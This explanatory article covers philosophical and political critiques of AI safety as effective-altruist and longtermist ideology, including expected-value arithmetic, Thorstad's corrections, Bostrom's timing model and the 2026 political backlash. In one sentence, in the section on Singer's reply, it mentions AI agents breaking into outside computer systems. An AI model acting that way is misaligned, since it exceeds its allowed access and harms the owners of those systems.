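# Critiques of AI safety as utilitarian ideology: TESCREAL, longtermism and effective altruism

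## What are effective altruism and longtermism, and who objects to their influence on AI safety?

Effective altruism is a movement, begun in Oxford around 2009, that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Longtermism, which developed within the movement, is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), effective altruism has helped shape and fund parts of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Since 2015, philosophers and AI ethicists outside AI safety have argued that the field's priorities come from the movement's utilitarian morality rather than from evidence about AI.

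### The moral vocabulary

Consequentialism is the family of views that judge acts only by their results, so a consequentialist may see nothing wrong with a lie that harms nobody and spares a friend some pain. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these views, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's wellbeing equally. A utilitarian doctor with a single dose of a drug gives it to the patient who will gain most, even if the other patient is her brother. Not every longtermist accepts utilitarianism. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) grants that longtermists often insist that they are uncertain which moral theory is correct, but she thinks they still lean towards utilitarian ones.

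Effective altruists usually compare uncertain actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, so someone who goes by expected value alone will choose it over saving 90 people for certain. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan recounts an example in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her review of *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. MacAskill was advising an Oxford student who was thinking of going into politics. He took the historical odds of such a student becoming a member of parliament (one in thirty), estimated the resources an average member controls, and valued the attempt at £8 million, which was more than the student's other career options.

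Effective altruists also need a common unit to compare very different benefits, and MacAskill uses the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Srinivasan works through an example in which a donor can either buy drugs for a 40-year-old with AIDS or cure a blind 20-year-old, at the same cost. The drugs raise the first patient's quality of life from 50 to 90 per cent for five years and add five more years at 90 per cent, for a total of 6.5 QALYs. The cure raises the second patient's quality of life from 40 to 100 per cent for 50 years, a gain of 30 QALYs, so an effective altruist would pay for the cure.

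MacAskill distinguishes longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is *a* key moral priority, from strong longtermism, the view that it is *the* key priority. An ordinary longtermist might support a vaccine stockpile partly for the sake of people who will live in a thousand years, whereas a strong longtermist would fund it ahead of treating the sick today whenever the two competed and the gain to the future looked larger.

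An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone and a permanent worldwide dictatorship. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if civilisation recovered, and much of the criticism starts from that exclusion.

### From bed nets to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, some years before effective altruism existed. He later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where many of the first longtermists worked.

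Effective altruism grew out of an argument about poverty. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026) recalls an essay he wrote 54 years earlier, which compared people in rich countries to someone walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. He argued that anyone would ruin a pair of shoes to save the child, and that distance makes no moral difference. Two Oxford graduate students, MacAskill and Toby Ord, acted on the argument. MacAskill promised to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year, and Ord everything above £18,000. In 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income and advises them where to give it. By 2015 people had pledged more than $400 million. The early causes were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms.

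A second organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. It based its career advice on counterfactuals, asking what would happen if a given person did not take a given job. As Srinivasan sets out the sums, a doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a career, but without her someone else would probably take the post and save most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, at $3,400 for each life saved, would save around 580 people who would otherwise have died. Effective altruists called the second path "earning to give". By 2015 MacAskill had stopped recommending the more harmful kinds of banking, after he and his colleagues conceded that the counterfactuals were harder to judge than they had thought.

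Effective altruism ranks causes by the good each pound does, so it will shift away from poverty if another cause appears to do more. Existential risk appears to, because so many people might live in the future that even a minute cut in the chance of extinction seems to outweigh almost any benefit to people alive now. In the summer of 2015 the movement held a three-day conference at Google's headquarters in California. Some sessions dealt with poverty and career choice, but existential risk dominated much of the event, and AI was the risk that worried the participants most. Srinivasan takes this account from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who was there, and adds that Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk were all major funders of research on existential risk. She asks who in the technology industry would not like to believe that their work has overwhelming humanitarian importance. Her suspicion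 about motives is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is real.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a funder that grew out of a charity evaluator and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, as Scribner notes. Around the same year, MacAskill and Ord began to use the word "longtermism". According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do enormous good but could also destroy humanity.

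Ord's *The Precipice*, published in early 2020, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in the summer of 2022, then brought the view to a general audience. MacAskill's book was a best-seller. The *New Yorker* profiled him, *Time* put a review of the book on its cover, and Musk endorsed it. Crary points out that both books treat hostile AI and engineered pathogens as more pressing than climate change, on the ground that they are more likely to end the human species.

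In November 2022, a few months after MacAskill's book appeared, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX declared bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest funders and the best-known example of earning to give. MacAskill had recommended that path to him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate. MacAskill also advised FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund. Crary lists the fund's commitments to organisations connected with MacAskill: $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, and roughly $7 million more in fellowships, prizes and the like. Bankman-Fried's later conviction for fraud badly damaged the movement's reputation.

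The affair is evidence of poor judgement about a donor and of advisers who were too closely tied to the money they advised on, but it bears very little on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Crary does not base her case on it. She calls the complaint about money correct but "desperately incomplete", because she thinks the fault lies in the moral theory and would remain even if every donor were honest.

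### The critics and their three claims

Srinivasan and Crary, two of the main critics, are moral philosophers, and neither bases her case on technical claims about AI. Srinivasan is not wholly hostile to the movement. Halfway through MacAskill's book, she set up a regular donation to a charity he recommends, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. But she rejects the demand to judge from "the point of view of the universe", the 19th-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's phrase for judging impartially, from no particular person's position. Crary takes the same objection further into politics, arguing that anyone who views people from such a distance cannot see how particular injustices came about or what would put them right.

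Émile Torres is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction. Torres identified with effective altruism and longtermism for about the first decade of their career, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. In the essay *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres describes a colleague at a Cambridge research centre who called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019. Torres strongly disagreed at first, but largely agreed a few months later.

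That history gives Torres an insider's knowledge of the texts and the people, but some of Torres's claims go further than the evidence supports. For example, the same essay calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Scribner cites an investigation by *Time* that found that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, but adds that neither Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

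Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who works on AI's present harms, such as discrimination, exploitation of workers and concentration of power. She and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they argued for treating the seven as one bundle.

Some dissent comes from inside the movement. Crary quotes Singer, whose essay inspired it, as doubting that the present is a uniquely decisive moment in history. Singer would rather help people escape poverty and get an education. He thinks this is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-run future, and worth doing regardless.

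Three claims run through this literature, and the people who make them often present them together:

- The arithmetic misleads, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives yields conclusions that nobody has good reason to act on.
- The moral standpoint is wrong, because nobody can work out what is right by adding up wellbeing from no particular person's position.
- The ancestry taints the field, because AI safety descends from movements with roots in eugenics, the project of improving the human stock, and has kept some of their aims.

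Each of these three claims can be true while the others are false. A utilitarian could reject the arithmetic because the probabilities are guesses. Crary rejects the standpoint, and would do so even if the probabilities were exact. She finds a racist strain in longtermist thinking, but says that her objections are "not at base about" the movement's origin among white men at an elite university. Srinivasan makes the first two claims in her review but not the third, about eugenics, which comes mainly from Gebru and Torres.

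### A political label in 2026

For most of a decade this was a quarrel among academics, journalists and people in the AI industry. It reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower AI development and chip makers' shares fell.

On 17 September the political news site Talking Points Memo ran *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*. Its writer, who admits to having no technical background, calls the popular versions of effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism (an intellectual subculture much concerned with extinction) a mix of absurd ideas. The writer is troubled that so many people who warn of catastrophe come from these circles, including Jacob Coxon, the AI researcher whose posts set off that month's alarm, but does not conclude from the absurdity of the ideas that AI is fine.

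Nathalie Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), published the same day by Tech Policy Press, shows less of it. She presents Gebru and Torres's analysis to officials and advocates as a warning about a "cult of AI", and complains that policy experts avoid the subject because it sounds too strange for polite company. Her main example is Musk, whose company SpaceX sold its shares to investors partly on the promise that the world is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks people can. He is a good example of someone who wants such systems built quickly, but a weaker one for a charge against AI safety, since many of the people who work on it want development to slow down.

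Left-wing magazines took up the theme in the autumn. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the technology elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a narrower and more testable accusation, that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. On the other side, Singer reports that donors guided by GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, have sent $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives. That figure is a cumulative total, so it cannot settle whether the movement's spending is shifting as Jacobin claims.

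US defence officials used the movement's name as an insult. Scribner reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X in mid-September, and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold found in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) that by 17 September the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in an online campaign for AI.

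The background to this hostility was a dispute over a military contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had spoken of "defective altruism" earlier in the year. According to Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, he was aiming at Anthropic, which had balked at a contract that would have let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

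The officials and the philosophers attack the same movement for nearly opposite reasons. The officials object that effective altruists hold AI back, which they think would let China win the race and constrain the American military. Srinivasan and Crary object that the movement is too comfortable with wealth and power, and that it turns attention away from people who are suffering now. Gebru wants governments and companies to address the harms AI already causes, which the officials do not ask for. Futrelle treats the administration's version as a conspiracy theory but also faults effective altruism for excesses of its own.

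In using the label, the officials also make a claim about how dangerous AI is. President Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. Nolan and Forlini argue that attacks on the movement help opponents of regulation discredit wider worry about AI. That worry extends far beyond the movement. They cite a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, whereas Singer counts effective altruists in the tens of thousands. The poll does not show that the public is right, and the movement may have helped spread the fear.

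Singer answers the Defense Department mostly by citing lives saved through global health work. This is a reasonable reply to officials who mock the movement, but it does not address Crary's complaint that longtermists turned away from such work. On AI, Singer relies on warnings from the people who build the systems and on recent cases in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems. He does not appeal to the trillions of people who might one day live.

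## Does counting future lives distort priorities about AI?

Singer can defend concern about AI without mentioning future generations, but many longtermists make them central to their argument. Critics who say that counting future lives is misleading are objecting to these longtermists.

### Large numbers and tiny probabilities

Srinivasan takes her example from Bostrom, who estimates that 10^52 people (a one followed by 52 zeros) might live in the future if humanity learns to travel between the stars and run human minds on computers. Suppose that this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that someone can cut the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-20. The expected gain is:

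10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

Srinivasan gives the result as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion living people, or 10^20 lives. Bostrom printed the same multiple in 2013, and both are too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the figure changes nobody's conclusion, which is a reason for unease. When the assumed population is this large, almost any probability gives the same answer.

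Torres made the objection more vivid in a 2021 essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, by imagining MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, in front of two buttons. One button saves a million living people. The other very slightly raises the chance that 10^14 future people will come to exist. Greaves and MacAskill had written in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that if there are 10^14 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives (10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6). On that reckoning the buttons are equally good, so the two philosophers would have to toss a coin to choose between them.

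Torres's description of the second button omits that a lower risk of extinction also protects everyone alive now, so pressing it would save about 80 living people on average (8 billion × 10^-8). That is still far short of a million, and most people would press the first button without hesitating. Greaves and MacAskill get their tie by assuming that value is total welfare, which gives a possible person's life the same weight as an actual person's. They call this assumption controversial and argue that their main conclusion can hold without it.

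Torres also objects to the conclusions such reasoning can lead to. In a 2013 dissertation, the longtermist Nick Beckstead found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. The case for AI safety does not need that claim, but the claim shows what can follow from valuing people for their effects on the distant future. In a second essay, *Against longtermism*, Torres warns that putting humanity's potential above everything else could expose actual people to extreme harm.

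Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view would excuse atrocities, because they think the prohibitions on serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so. That addresses the danger that a dictator would kill for the sake of the future, but not the danger that a foundation would stop buying mosquito nets, which seems more likely.

Srinivasan's greater worry is that people can use such models to tell themselves "exactly what we want to hear". She has in mind the technology industry's interest in the risk from AI. She describes the remedy as investment in "AI research", which conflates work that makes AI more powerful with work that makes it safer. The confusion is understandable, though, because some of the safety teams that Greaves and MacAskill list were inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also build AI systems.

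### What a billion dollars buys

Greaves and MacAskill also give an AI example with less extreme probabilities. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, well below the 1 to 10 per cent they take from expert judgement. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The money would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and each $100 would lower it by one in a trillion.

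The number of lives saved then depends on who is counted. The first three rows of the table are Greaves and MacAskill's own estimates, and the next two apply their assumptions to people alive today. The last row is their figure for malaria nets.

| Who counts | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^24 future people | 1 trillion | a hundred-millionth of a cent |
| 10^18 future people | 1 million | a hundredth of a cent |
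| 10^14 future people | 100 | $1 |
| 8 billion people alive today | 0.008 | $12,500 |
| 330 million Americans alive today | 0.00033 | about $300,000 |
| Malaria nets, for comparison | 0.025 | $4,000 |

The first three rows give some support to Srinivasan's suspicion. An analyst can change the answer ten-billion-fold by choosing a different future population, and there is no way to check that choice. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest scenario to which someone assigns any probability tends to determine the whole estimate. Even a 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives.

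If only living people count, the $1 billion saves about 80,000 of them, at roughly three times the cost per life of malaria nets. A donor who accepts these assumptions and wants to save as many living people as possible should buy nets.

Rich governments, however, pay far more than $12,500 to save a life. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. Even counting only American lives, AI safety would cost the US government about a fortieth of that per life saved. So on these assumptions, the case for public spending on AI safety doesn't depend on counting future lives, although the case for choosing it over the best charities does.

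Less cautious assumptions can change the ranking of charities too. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and $1 billion still prevents one in 100 catastrophes, the cost falls to $250 for each living person saved, far below the cost of saving a life with bed nets. If the money prevents only one in 10,000, the cost rises to $25,000. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much good AI safety spending does. This lack of evidence is a bigger problem for the argument about living people than any dispute over who will inhabit the galaxy.

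### Corrections from inside the argument

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that a world with more happy lives is better. He still concludes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that longtermists have inflated the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude.

His first correction concerns how long the risk must stay low. Bostrom had calculated that if Earth can support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That calculation holds only if the reduction applies to the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. The seemingly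 tiny improvement therefore requires the risk per century to fall roughly a hundred-thousandfold and stay that low for ten million centuries, nearly all of them beyond our control.

The second correction accounts for the other ways humanity might die out. Preventing a pandemic this century achieves less if a war is likely to kill everyone in the next. With a 20 per cent risk in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. Thorstad applies this correction to a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme, which had assumed a population of ten billion for a million years. One version of the estimate put the cost of saving a year of life at $18 to $50. Including the 20 per cent risk raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000, or between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in the present century. The best global health charities save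 a year of life for about $100.

Third, he corrects the assumption that the population will stay large. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion.

The same reasoning greatly reduces the estimated benefit in the AI example. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and the overall risk stays at 20 per cent per century. Surviving this century then leads to 40 billion more lives on average, instead of 10^24. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save about 480,000 people, of whom 80,000 are alive now, at roughly $2,100 each. That makes AI safety about twice as good a buy as malaria nets, compared with 40 trillion times as good in the original calculation.

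Longtermists can reply that the risk may be high now and then fall for good, perhaps once humanity learns to manage its most dangerous technologies. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, starting from the possibility of a vast and happy future population. Longtermists do not need to be confident of such a future. A 1 per cent chance that the risk soon falls almost to zero and that 10^24 people follow gives 10^22 expected lives, enough for the future to dominate the calculation again. But the result then depends almost entirely on that 1 per cent, which nobody knows how to estimate.

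### When is a probability too small to act on?

Some people accept expected value for ordinary choices but refuse to follow it when the probabilities are extremely small. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

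Ignoring small probabilities also creates a problem. Greaves and MacAskill cite work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller chance of winning than the last but a much larger prize. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit at the start to the long shot at the end must, at some point in the series, refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however large the prize offered in exchange. That seems unreasonable too, so every option has an implication that is hard to accept.

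For AI, the strength of the objection depends on how large the risk is. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey is weak evidence because it is four years old and because, in an earlier survey, small changes in the wording of the questions produced implausibly large changes in the answers. Still, it shows that worry about catastrophe is not limited to people who multiply tiny probabilities by vast populations.

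If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a $1 billion programme removes a hundredth of that risk, the programme has a one in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. People act on much smaller chances. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet.

The objection still has some force against asking small donors to give to AI safety instead of malaria nets, even if it fails against public spending. If it costs $10 billion to lower the risk by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by one in 100 billion.

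### The case for people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue for public spending with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a 17 per cent chance that a catastrophe will kill at least five billion people in the next century. This gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

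They then suppose that $400 billion of precautions would lower the decade's risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year for ten years. The precautions are still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

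AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, so the favourable total doesn't show that the AI spending is worthwhile. On the same assumptions, though, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. The risk estimate is the weaker part of the case. The 10 per cent figure comes from Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, and a critic can doubt it while accepting the method used by Shulman and Thornley, who call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

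Shulman and Thornley also concede a good deal to the critics. They write that the usual longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for minute reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut Social Security and medical care, or pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for what passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as following the longtermist argument would.

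Some of the most alarmed writers on AI make an argument that does not depend on future people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would almost certainly kill everyone. They want a global ban on advanced AI. If their forecast is right, the deaths of the eight billion people alive today are reason enough for a ban, and counting future people would not make the forecast more likely to be right.

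It would be natural to expect that counting only living people makes the case for slowing AI down more modest but leaves it pointing the same way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that it can point the other way. Some 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure their diseases and stop ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, then it raises life expectancy whenever:

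(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. These figures compare launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom also accounts for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, the best course under many of his assumptions is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

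Counting future generations can favour waiting much longer to build superintelligence. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Longtermists may therefore be more cautious about timing than people who give future generations less weight.

Bostrom does not present the result as his final view. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. The opening note to the version he posted online warns that other important factors would have to be considered. These caveats did not reassure the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, whose worries about Bostrom's earlier arithmetic Torres had quoted in 2021. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present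 circumstances.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the prospect of living 1,400 years, which is supported only by an expectation about what superintelligent medicine could do. Many people would also refuse to risk the life they have for a chance at a much longer one. Bostrom allows for this in his later models, which lengthens the delays he recommends. His result is also compatible with Shulman and Thornley's, since people who want superintelligence soon have good reason to pay for safety research first.

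### Do present harms lose out?

Torres argues that money and effort spent on existential risk come at the expense of people suffering now. Longtermists' own writing gives this some support. Bostrom once warned against frittering resources away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", a phrase that even Singer called harsh when applied to helping the global poor.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate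 harms, which still concerned them much more.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that fear of extinction makes people worry less about other harms. It is little evidence about funding or legislation. Foundations have limited budgets and legislatures have limited time, so work on extinction can displace work on discrimination even if survey respondents worry about both. Reading a few headlines is also very different from being lobbied for years.

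Greaves and MacAskill report that in 2020, before the AI boom, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the only major foundation with the risks of superintelligence as a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. A larger AI budget since then would be evidence that AI crowded out other causes only if the funder had given those causes less than it otherwise would have. Even the older budget meant choosing between AI risk and other causes, since at $4,000 a life, $30 million spent on malaria nets would save about 7,500 people a year.

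## Is the utilitarian way of judging at fault, whatever the numbers?

Comparing malaria nets with AI safety by the cost of each life saved makes sense only if donors ought to produce as much wellbeing as possible with their money. Srinivasan and Crary reject that premise, so better estimates of the risk from AI would not resolve their objection.

### The fistula hospital and the bereaved friend

Srinivasan takes her main example from MacAskill's book. He visited a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, a childbirth injury, and hugged some of the patients. He later decided not to donate to the hospital's main charitable backer, because he could do more good elsewhere and because it was "arbitrary" that he had met these women and not others in need. Srinivasan replies that it is just as arbitrary which friends and relatives a person has, yet those ties matter morally once they are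 part of a life. She thinks even a brief hug may change what someone owes. She also asks whether it is fair that the women have a condition that costs too much to be "worth" treating.

Srinivasan also imagines a choice between consoling a bereaved friend for a few hours and spending those hours earning money for charity. On utilitarian reasoning, you should earn the money. A more relaxed effective altruist would let you stay with your friend as long as you do enough good at other times. Srinivasan thinks you should stay because your friend is in distress, whether or not you have done enough good elsewhere.

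She then asks how much the movement demands. Doing the most good possible would be a radical demand, and someone who took it seriously might have to give up the cinema and drinks at the pub. Trying to do some good doesn't need a new movement, because every decent person already believes in it. Effective altruists usually reply that they ask for something in between, the most good possible with a fixed share of one's resources, typically a tenth of income or more. This position is coherent, and not every decent person already holds it, since many give to causes that have touched them personally. It also leaves plenty of time for friends. But it doesn't settle the case of the hospital, because MacAskill was deciding where to give money he had already set aside for charity.

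Most of the movement's advice does not depend on strict impartiality. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes this point in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays that Crary co-edited. A large benefit can outweigh a small one even if the donor cares much less about the person who receives it. MacAskill's rule of thumb is that a pound does about 100 times as much good in a poor country as in a rich one. By her own weighting, a British donor who cares 20 times as much about a neighbour as about a stranger abroad would still do five times as much good by giving abroad.

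The philosopher Jeff McMahan answered Srinivasan in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). He argues that if having my own life to lead excuses me from saving a stranger, it should also excuse me for killing one whenever that matters as much to my plans. This argument is weak, because most people think killing is worse than failing to rescue, so they can accept the excuse for not rescuing and reject it for killing. His objection to her reliance on "our everyday sense of the ethical life" is stronger, since ordinary people once accepted slavery and ridiculed those who campaigned against it.

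McMahan also denies that effective altruism depends on utilitarianism, though he grants that many or even most of its advocates are utilitarians. Singer's drowning child argument appeals to an intuition that almost everyone shares, and anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find fault with the argument. Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at Wharton, similarly says in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that people can have strong reasons to help those in need without believing that morality is about maximising total happiness.

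### Crary's case against reform from within

Crary wants to show that the fault is more basic than a neglect of friends. Her *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) starts from the institutional critique, which economists and political theorists had already made. They argue that effective altruists favour simple acts with quick, measurable results, and neglect collective efforts to change the institutions that keep causing the suffering. Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* records a similar complaint from activists and aid providers, who think the movement overlooks equality and rights.

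Her evidence comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by the movement's methods. For 2019 it gave one of its two highest ratings to at least eight groups that work on farmed animals. Six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two, the Good Food Institute and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, concentrated more on structural change. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its estimates for short-term welfare reforms than in those for long-term efforts to change the system.

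Crary fears that such reforms will help factory farming survive. The ratings also disadvantage groups whose achievements are hard to measure, such as vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of the US that work through churches and local markets. The activist Enbion Micah Aan (2026) makes much the same complaint, that utilitarian activism works from the top down and changes nothing fundamental.

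Six out of eight is lopsided, but one evaluator's ratings for one year cannot show that the six were the wrong choice. Crary admits that welfare reforms can spare many animals pain and might even hasten the end of factory farming. The reforms might also prolong it, and only evidence about their consequences could settle which is true.

She then turns to what she calls the philosophical critique, which concerns how anyone knows what matters. Effective altruists try to judge from no particular standpoint. Crary, following mid-century Oxford philosophers including Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, holds that values can be real features of the world that only someone with the right sensibility can see. For instance, an observer who only recorded what a foreman said to his workers might miss that he was humiliating them, while someone who knew the history between them would see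 it at once.

If that is right, Crary argues, "the most good" has no clear sense, and acting rightly means responding justly to the circumstances, which sometimes call for improving people's wellbeing and sometimes for giving them what they are owed. Suppose a treasurer could break a promise to repay a creditor and spend the money on medicine for strangers. Many effective altruists would say that repaying the creditor produces a worse result, even if they agreed that the treasurer must keep her promise. Crary would deny that the result is worse, because she recognises no standard outside morality for judging results.

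This depends on a disputed theory of value. At the crucial point, Crary says only that it is "by no means obvious" that the defenders of abstract reasoning have the better arguments, which does not show that they are wrong.

Her composite critique combines the two complaints. If people can understand unjust institutions only from an engaged standpoint, then effective altruists cannot fix their neglect of institutions with better measurements, because their method keeps them from seeing the injustice. In support, she cites feminist, anti-racist and anti-colonial writers who argue that supposedly neutral standpoints often belong to an elite. She therefore wants effective altruists to abandon their principles, not just adjust their methods.

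### Could effective altruists back a revolution?

Srinivasan concedes more than Crary does. She accepts that effective altruists could in principle support an anti-capitalist revolution if it would do the most good, and could count justice or dignity among the goods. They could even earn to give for radical causes, as Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill and supported Marx. Her doubt is practical, since a revolution might create an unrecognisable world of unrecognisable people, and it is hard to see how anyone could put a value or a probability on that.

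Jeff Sebo and Singer gave a similar answer in a 2018 chapter that Crary discusses. They want effective altruists to assess how tactics work within and across social movements, using history and social, political and economic theory. Crary calls this type of reply valid "to some extent", but objects that it still judges movements by their causal effects, although these movements aim to change the norms a society lives by.

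In *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, Syme offers a version of the objection that is easier to test. He thinks effective altruists underrate speculative analysis of how societies work, and may therefore support measures that keep a harmful system going. Replying that they could consider revolution in principle doesn't answer him, because his complaint is about the evidence they use in practice. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, likewise advises critics to examine effective altruism's working assumptions rather than its core principles. One such assumption is that each extra pound spent on a problem does less good than the last.

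McMahan defends individual giving by arguing that condemning donors because they don't attack the root causes of poverty is like condemning a doctor who treats war victims because he isn't working to abolish war. He says individuals have to decide what to do based on what other people will actually do. Berkey adds that anyone choosing between aid and a political campaign should consider how likely each is to succeed, and he thinks both may be morally required.

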